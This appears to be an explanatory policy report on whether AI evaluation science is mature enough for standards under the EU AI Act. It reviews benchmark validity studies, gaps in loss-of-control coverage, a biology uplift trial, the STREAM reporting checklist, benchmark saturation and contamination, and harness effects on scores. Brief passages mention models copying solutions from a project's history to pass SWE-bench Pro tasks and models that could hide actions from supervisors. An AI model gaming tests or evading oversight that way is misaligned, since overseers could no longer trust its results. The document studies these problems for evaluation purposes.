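The industry submission that opposed compulsory outside testing described evaluation science as young. On the view that it is too young for standards, nobody should fix the meaning of "state of the art" yet, because every candidate discussed so far, whether company, committee, official or expert, would be choosing among tests that nobody fully understands.

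### What a standard takes for granted

The rule for lorry brakes works because engineers agree that stopping distance matters and know how to measure it, but evaluators of AI models are not yet in that position. One team may test "hacking ability" with 700 questions on network security and another with fifty simulated servers, and nobody knows how well either score predicts whether a model could attack a real company. A committee that made one of these tests the standard would be voting on a scientific question that research has not yet answered.

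Choosing a standard test too early could also do harm. Developers want high scores on tests of safeguards and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Harmonised standards are public, so a developer that knew the tasks could get both by training its model to refuse them, without making it safer anywhere else. A developer that tries several training methods and keeps the one with the best results also fits its model to the test, even if unintentionally. The presumption of conformity would add to the false assurance by protecting a provider that ran a poor test exactly as prescribed.

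Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating deceptive behaviour, made the scientific part of this argument in *We need a Science of Evals* (2024). It argued that evaluation results were not yet reliable enough for the high-stakes decisions companies and lawmakers might base on them, partly because small changes to a prompt could change a model's score, and it called for more research on methods.

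Many researchers have since made the same diagnosis, but few conclude that all standards should wait. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for example, says the science is in its early stages but also describes "a pressing need for shared standards". Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to standardise.

### What 445 benchmarks claim to measure

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, or how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. They searched about 46,000 papers from leading conferences for those on language model benchmarks and used an AI model to discard irrelevant results. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining papers and answered the same questions about each benchmark.

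About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from data that was easy to get, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to see. For example, examiners who ban calculators in a mathematics exam choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's good score on that exam does not show that it can handle awkward ones. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

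This is good evidence that the science is immature, with two qualifications. The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it omits company tests that were not peer reviewed, including the private ones in recent system cards. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore rough, but they would have to be badly wrong for statistical testing to be common.

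Researchers can investigate what a test measures by comparing it with other tests. Models' scores on two hacking tests should rise and fall together, and should track scores on unrelated tests less closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 benchmarks.

Some tests are also much less contested than others. Few people would dispute that ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards exploiting certain flaws in a browser engine. The dispute is over whether the score predicts real attacks. A committee could therefore agree on how to run such a test long before it agreed on which score is safe.

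### Hardly any questions on loss of control

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether popular benchmarks cover the Code's risks at all. The Code lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that may lead to systemic risk. The study included 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and 9 propensities, such as discriminatory bias.

They reviewed the public documents of five large developers, then selected five widely used benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 of these with every capability or propensity that each question tested. The researchers compared three AI models' labels with the experts' and had the model that agreed best label the whole collection. They then decided which labels bear on each of the Code's four specified risks and counted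 the questions with those labels.

| Risk | Questions | Share of the total | What most of them test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Factual errors and social bias |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | General tendencies to cause harm or break the law |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Tendency to break the law |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Ethics |

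The 0.4% figure overstates how well the questions cover loss of control. Three of the capabilities behind that risk had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. Of the 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still hide its actions from its supervisors. The other 31 questions make up 0.016% of the full question set.

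The figure for manipulation is misleading too. Prandi and colleagues classed many ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination, then counted hallucination as part of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. They also added the categories together, even though one question can belong to several.

The total may be inflated. It includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. That is about eight times the size of MMLU's usual test set, so the count probably includes the training questions distributed with it. An inflated total would affect the percentages but not the zeros.

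A more important limitation is the study's choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and the specialised, often confidential work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo. They found 31 questions on offensive hacking, whereas ExploitGym alone has 869 hacking tasks. Their study shows that general benchmarks cannot satisfy Article 55 on their own, but it does not show that developers lack tests for these risks.

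For loss of control, however, a committee would still have little common practice to start from. No test of AI research ability appears in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards of September 2026.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Biology has more established tests, so researchers can ask whether models that score well on them also help people in practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's published scores with those of human experts on six chemistry and biology tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts took a harder version of the virology test. From these results, one might expect a beginner using such a model to do well in a laboratory.

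In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had internet access only. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus of a type common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

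The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI managed this (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 69% to 55%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they later pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

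Participants' records suggest why the models' high test scores translated into so little practical benefit. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A benchmark of direct questions to the model does not test either skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

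The trial is weaker evidence that AI had no effect than the headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The trial is even less informative about later models, because all the models it tested dated from mid-2025. A newer one may get the sequences right or explain its advice better, and people may also have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so a provider cannot cite this one to dismiss a worrying biology score such as Astra's.

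The trial supports the case against making question sets the standard, because a provider could run them perfectly and still misjudge how much a model helps a beginner. But a laboratory trial could not easily replace them. This one took 39 working days, nearly twice the 20 that the Code gives as an example, and the AI group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial.

### One index, several rankings

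Another approach is to combine existing benchmarks and score models on all four of the Code's specified risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) does this for 18 models, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. In its Systemic Risk Index, a higher score means a safer model.

They first run each item as published, but leave the result out of the score because the model may have memorised the item. They then vary the item's wording, tone and framing, and add a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider. Finally, they place the request in a simulated workplace, with documents and some pressure to get the task done.

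A model's rank depends heavily on how the index combines these results. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72, but if only the worst response to each item counts, Gemma scores 50 and Llama 36. Across the 18 models, this change lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of the drop would occur even if failures were random. A model with an independent 90% chance of behaving safely in each condition would average 90, but it would be safe in all five conditions on only 59% of items (0.9^5), and in all six on 53% if another condition were added.

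Users can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it. If s is the safety score, c is capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is the weight given to capability, the combined score is

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The weight w sets how much capability counts relative to behaviour, from 0 (only behaviour) to 1 (only capability). A hypothetical strong model that behaves well (s = 85, c = 60) outscores a weak one that behaves badly (s = 60, c = 15) by 85 to 60 when w is 0, but trails it by 58 to 71 when w is 0.5. Both rankings are defensible, because a capable model can do more damage if its good behaviour fails, but no scientific finding determines the right weight.

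The choice of benchmarks matters too. Emmerson and colleagues chose those they thought gave the clearest evidence for each risk, and they accept that other experts might choose differently. Rewording can also change what an item tests. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items kept the original harm, but only four of eight paraphrases on manipulation did. Overall, the AI judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed less well on manipulation.

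Emmerson and colleagues say that the index does not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance, but users may miss this. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. Although the survey was small and self-reported, it gives some support to the worry about false assurance.

One remedy is to report results separately instead of merging them. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) do this for eight dimensions, including safety and human oversight, in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They mark a dimension "not applicable" when no suitable test exists, and anyone who needs a single score must declare the weights before scoring. They also check the quality of the evaluation itself. However, they have not yet validated the framework in practice, and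 they exclude fields without mature tests, such as robotics.

### Agreeing on procedure and reporting first

The main reply to the argument that the science is too immature for standards is that evaluators can agree on how to build and report a test before they agree on what its score means. Article 55 already requires providers to test their models, and waiting would not suspend that duty. Without shared rules, each provider would report whatever it liked, which would also make it harder for the science to mature.

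Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. They recommend that builders define what they are measuring, exclude other influences on the score, choose representative tasks, explain any reuse of old data, guard against leaked answers, use statistics, study the model's errors and justify the test's validity. Builders can follow these procedures without a committee choosing a particular benchmark.

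Clinical trials offer a precedent for standardised reporting. Researchers follow a common guideline, CONSORT, whatever treatment they are testing, and Hong and colleagues followed it in their biology trial. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a similar guideline for model reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 items, some of which are alternatives.

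| Group | Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Purpose | The ability tested, and the attacker and misuse it relates to |
| | Meaning of scores | Which results would show that the model has or lacks the ability |
| | Example | At least one question and answer |
| Test and grading | Size | The number of questions or tasks |
| | Format | The type of answer and the scoring method |
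| | Answer key | Who wrote it and how they checked it |
| | Human graders: people | Their qualifications and recruitment |
| | Human graders: process | Their instructions and how they worked |
| | Human graders: agreement | How far they agreed |
| | AI grader: model | Which model, with any modifications |
| | AI grader: process | Its instructions and how it graded |
| | AI grader: check | Any comparison with human or other AI graders |
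| Elicitation | Version | The exact model version |
| | Safeguards | Which were active, and any adjustments for them |
| | Technique | How testers brought out the model's ability |
| Results | Scores | Typical figures, such as the mean or maximum |
| | Uncertainty | The margin of error and number of runs |
| | Variations | Results under other test conditions |
| Comparison | Human baseline: people | Who took the test and how the developer recruited them |
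| | Human baseline: scores | Their results, and how their test differed from the model's |
| | Human baseline: effort | How the developer got them to perform well |
| | No human baseline: reason | Why one would be unsuitable or impractical |
| | No human baseline: substitute | Another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | Conclusion | The model's overall ability or risk, and the evidence for it |
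| | Refutation | What would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance |
| | Forecast | How well models may soon perform |
| | Time | How long staff had to interpret the results before release |
| | Disagreement | Any notable dispute about what the results mean |

Each item earns full, half or no credit. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a national AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

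OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra can fill in five of these items for its test of hands-on laboratory knowledge:

- **Purpose:** to help judge whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.
- **Meaning of scores:** 80% is the danger threshold, based on experts' performance.
- **Size:** 60 questions.
- **Format:** multiple choice, scored both with and without credit for refusals.
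- **Scores:** 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct.

With these details, a reader can check the conclusion, which the 90% figure alone would not allow. If the reader leaves out the 16 refusals, 44 answers remain, and the score is 86%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 73% to 94%. That interval includes the 80% threshold, so the test cannot show whether Astra is above it when scored this way.

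Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Together, the reports at least partly met more than two-thirds of the criteria, but each report generally met far fewer for any one evaluation, so developers could improve substantially by copying one another. None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, including those on example questions, full details of elicitation and evidence that would refute the conclusion.

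The virology test in the o3 report shows why the format item matters. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct choice. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill that the easier format had hidden.

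### What good reporting cannot repair

STREAM does not assess the quality of a test. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", provided that readers get enough information to see this. OpenAI's protein-binding test, on which Astra scored below the level of guessing, is a good example. Readers of an honest report can see the fault, but they cannot tell whether Astra has the skill. Honest reporting cannot make up for weak elicitation either, because readers may learn not to trust a low score but still do not know the true one.

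A full report of a model's results on a question set also does not show how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. STREAM asks developers to acknowledge such limits, but only a different kind of study can measure what the question set misses. The first version of the standard does not fully cover such studies or red-teaming.

The most serious gap is that STREAM grades only the evaluations in a report, so a developer could get full marks for its biology tests without ever checking whether its model can evade oversight. The AI Office would need to use the standard alongside the Code's list of risks and ask for evidence on each risk. For loss of control, it would often have to accept new and poorly validated tests, because the popular benchmarks contain almost nothing on it.

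## How long a benchmark lasts and whether official texts can keep up

Even a well-validated benchmark soon stops being useful, which complicates the dispute over who should define the state of the art. A standards committee or the AI Office could name a benchmark in an official text, but this would help providers only if the benchmark stayed useful for longer than it takes to write the text and later revise it.

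Benchmarks stop being useful for three main reasons. Models may improve until they get nearly everything right (saturation). Some tasks may be faulty, so that a right answer is marked wrong or a wrong one right. Answers may also leak into the models' training data (contamination). *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes the saturation of reasoning benchmarks to better models and training methods, and probably to leaked data as well. The cause matters because harder tasks help when models have improved but don't fix a faulty answer key.

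Three benchmarks have well-documented histories: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which test programming, and FrontierMath Tier 4, which tests mathematics. None measures a danger directly, although OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its risk policy.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and has not broken anything else. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. In August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

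Developers soon quoted SWE-bench Verified routinely when they released models. In the six months to early 2026, however, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

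In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the task description did not require. One hidden test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the task description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also checked two others that the human programmer had fixed at the same time.

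OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the 500. If none of them could be solved fairly, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

The audit did not cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably, where the tests might be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives some evidence that passing the tests is not enough. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them. The maintainers came from only three of the 12 projects, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks. Still, some errors in the benchmark make models look weaker than they are and others make them look stronger, and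 nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

OpenAI also found contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test for memorised content. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the worst cases for this. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the extent of the contamination is unclear.

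OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, 18 months after publishing the benchmark. Other evaluators did not all stop at once. Epoch AI still has a page, *SWE-bench Verified*, for its own results on 484 of the tasks. It once judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, but the page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

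In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic programming tasks from Scale AI. OpenAI had found much less contamination in it, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too.

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. After AI agents examined these more closely, a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspect task and put the number at 249 (34.1%).

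These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, but the engineers judged leniency to be the main fault in only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder or misled the model. The model may have guessed what the tests required, or the answers may have been in its training data.

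Answers can also leak without entering the training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes. Removing that record from the test environment would prevent this.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. It had lasted four and a half months. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the whole set also found faults and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The auditor had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

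### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems and kept 48 of them private. Some of the problems would take a specialist several days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model in mid-July scored 6.3%, or 3 of the 48. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the new model and described the benchmark as saturated.

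The early and late scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were hitting it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected edition came out on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

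A rough calculation shows how much of the rise in scores could be due to repaired problems rather than better models. If all 19 of those problems were private and had been impossible to answer correctly as first written, only 29 of the original 48 were answerable, and no model could have scored much above 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would then be about 62% of the answerable problems, and models would have improved by about 36 percentage points since then, rather than the 60 implied by the published scores.

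A leak could have raised OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, because the company funded the benchmark and can see many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI can see every problem but not every solution, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions the company had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these comparisons could have missed a small leak.

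A leak could not explain Astra's score either, unless Epoch has since shown OpenAI more of the problems. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Even if OpenAI could not see any of the seven deleted problems, 13 problems it could not see would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. Tier 4 therefore seems to have become too easy within 14 months mainly because models got better at mathematics.

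### The replacements

OpenAI's results for Astra leave out every version of SWE-bench and instead use newer programming benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. The gap between models varies widely across these benchmarks. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.3 percentage points behind Astra on DeepSWE but almost 39 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A committee that had to name one of these benchmarks today would have little basis for its choice.

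In mathematics, Epoch AI has moved on to unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures, all still open in August 2026, from a list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%). The benchmark is far from saturated, but for now it distinguishes ordinary models nearly as poorly as a saturated one would, since most of them will score close to zero.

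Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) expects this to be a general pattern. Older benchmarks typically used text-only tasks that a human expert could do in a few hours and a computer could easily grade. Epoch AI argues that to stay difficult for models, a benchmark now has to give up at least one of these features or use tasks that human experts cannot do, and that such benchmarks take more time and money to make.

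### The benchmarks and the official texts, in months

The table puts the three benchmarks and the main official texts in order of duration.

| Benchmark or text | What the figure measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI's recommendation, February to July 2026 | 4.5 |
| Code: Model Report | Normal interval between updates | 6 |
| Code: first edition | Drafting | 11 |
| Code: a company's safety framework | Longest interval between assessments | 12 |
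| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Launch to 97.6%, July 2025 to September 2026 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Launch to OpenAI's withdrawal, August 2024 to February 2026 | 18 |
| Code: review | Longest interval planned | 24 |
| First standard for the AI Act | Request to adoption, May 2023 to July 2026 | 38 |

The figure for the standard understates how long the process takes. Pouget and colleagues record that the European Commission released a first draft of its request in May 2022, a year before the formal one. The Commission also reviews the standard after its adoption.

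A simple formula shows what would happen if such a text named a benchmark. Suppose the drafters choose a brand-new benchmark on the day they start, take D months to finish, and then leave the text unchanged for C months. If the benchmark is useful for L months, it is still useful for this share of the text's time in force:

(L − D) / C

The Code took 11 months to draft, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, and may go 24 months without a review. A benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, which lasted 18 months, would outlast the drafting by 7 months, or 29% of the 24 months before a review. One like FrontierMath Tier 4 would outlast it by 3 months, or about 13%. If a standard takes 38 months to draft, the share is zero for both because neither benchmark would last until it was finished.

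Drafters could do better by choosing a benchmark just before publication. If they had chosen Tier 4 on the day the Code was published in July 2025, the benchmark would have been useful for 14 of the 24 months. If they had chosen SWE-bench Verified, which was far better known at the time, the Code would have named the right test for seven and a half months and a discredited one for the other sixteen and a half.

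Even a benchmark chosen late in drafting can be outdated by the time a standard is adopted. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified almost five months before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, and withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro four days before. EN 18286 concerns quality management and had no reason to name a coding test, but a testing standard on the same timetable would have had to find a third benchmark in its final week.

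Only the documents in the table that companies write themselves could have kept pace. A company must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months after it places the model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate, as Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains. A provider that relied on SWE-bench Verified would have had such a reason in February 2026. These documents can change quickly because no outsider has to agree to the change, but this also lets a company drop a test because its results are inconvenient. The AI Office's guidance has no fixed cycle and could change almost as quickly, although its first guidance on systemic-risk responsibility took 15 months.

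An outdated benchmark can sometimes still be useful in an official text. Epoch AI's benchmark makers argue in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that saturation is less alarming than it seems. A model that fails most of an easy hacking test, even after serious efforts to draw out its abilities, probably can't manage a hard one, so a regulator could still use the easy test to identify models that need little further checking. This works only if the tasks are sound, because a test that rejects correct answers makes a capable model look weak. With hacking, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

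### The remedies and their costs

The Code avoids the problem by setting criteria, such as rigour and state-of-the-art elicitation, and leaving the choice of test to the provider. Criteria can last for years, but they give providers less certainty, and somebody still has to check whether a particular test meets them, which is difficult. SWE-bench Verified would have looked excellent on paper in 2024, because three experts had reviewed every task. Two years later, human and AI auditors of SWE-bench Pro reached totals that differed by 49 tasks.

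The register that Eder and colleagues propose could name tests and remove them when the evidence changes. Epoch AI's "Flawed" label is a small working example. An official register would also have given the auditor who got no reply about SWE-bench Pro another place to send the results.

Its main cost is checking the tasks. OpenAI's first audit used six engineers per task and took at least 828 individual reviews. The second used five per task and took 1,430. Few universities could pay for that. If the AI Office relied on companies to do the audits, they would choose which benchmarks to examine, and a company has more reason to look for faults in a test on which its rivals do well. However, AI is making audits cheaper. OpenAI says that models can now find errors that would once have taken people too long to look for, and the review that found the errors in FrontierMath also used AI.

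A register would also have to specify the version of each benchmark. A provider that tested its model on FrontierMath in May 2026 and published in July would have used a version with errors in 42% of its problems. The Office would need to say whether that result still counted, or give providers a few months to switch versions.

Private tasks are the usual remedy for leaks, and OpenAI recommends investing in them. They protected FrontierMath reasonably well, but they also mean that few people can look for mistakes. Epoch dealt with faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, but its major correction came only in June, eleven months after the launch. Making tasks public does not necessarily solve this. Anyone could have audited SWE-bench Verified, but its faults went largely unreported for 18 months.

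It is also hard to keep tasks private during a test, because testers normally have to send them to the developer's servers. Epoch AI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers for data security, which was possible because the model was open. For closed models, the Commission's power to have a provider switch off its logging would help, but only in the Commission's own tests.

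Evaluators can instead renew the tasks regularly. OpenAI's new edition of ExploitBench uses flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new edition, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder, so memorisation of the old ones may not explain the whole drop. Either way, the new edition can measure improvement beyond Astra's level, which the original cannot.

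Renewing a benchmark makes it harder to compare results over time. A reader who saw only 78.5% for Sol on the original and 39% for Astra on the new edition would think that OpenAI's models had become worse at hacking. Evaluators can avoid this by running older models on the new tasks, as OpenAI did with Sol, but each rerun costs money and developers eventually withdraw old models. When Epoch AI increased its token limit, it reran only some recent, high-performing models.

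Finally, an official text could name a benchmark and give it an expiry date. This would at least prevent a discredited test from staying in force because nobody had time to revise the text. But the date is hard to choose. Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that when the best FrontierMath score was 50%, FrontierMath's makers expected saturation within a year or two. Saturation on the hardest tier took months. A one-year term for SWE-bench Pro, starting when OpenAI recommended it, would have kept the benchmark in force for seven and a half months after OpenAI withdrew its support.

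A score limit would not reliably replace an expiry date. If the text had retired any benchmark on which a model reached 90%, SWE-bench Verified would still have been in force when OpenAI abandoned it, because the best score was 80.9%. An expiry date can also arrive before a good replacement exists. Programming was in that position in July 2026, when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and, with no replacement to offer, asked others to build something better. The text would then need a fallback, such as the Code's general criteria, for months when no named benchmark was in force.

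## Whether a common protocol gives a common result

Two evaluators can run the same benchmark in the same month and get very different scores. If everyone followed a common protocol, their scores would probably agree but could still be wrong, because a protocol that makes a strong model look weak will do so in every laboratory.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds benchmarks. Players get no instructions, so they must discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. People can solve every game, though not always efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

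ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one official harness and 99.9% with another, with both scores published on the same day.

The harnesses carry over different information between moves. The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, carries over only the notes the model writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long.

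ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

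How much reasoning effort appears to matter depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, but in the Provider Adapter it hardly changes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. A protocol that fixed the reasoning effort but not the harness would therefore have left the more important setting uncontrolled.

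Oddly, the table also shows that in the Standard harness the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Readers cannot tell from the table whether this is a real effect or chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average. Its testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so the organisers evidently made an exception.

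### Which figure is the right one

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also argues that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface, deciding for itself what to write down.

The organisers have good reason to distrust harnesses built for their benchmark. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness built by hand for the benchmark, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly measured the builders' understanding of the game. According to the technology blog Noqta, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark, but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on. The Provider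 Adapter is permitted under this rule.

The case for the Provider Adapter comes from a July post by OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

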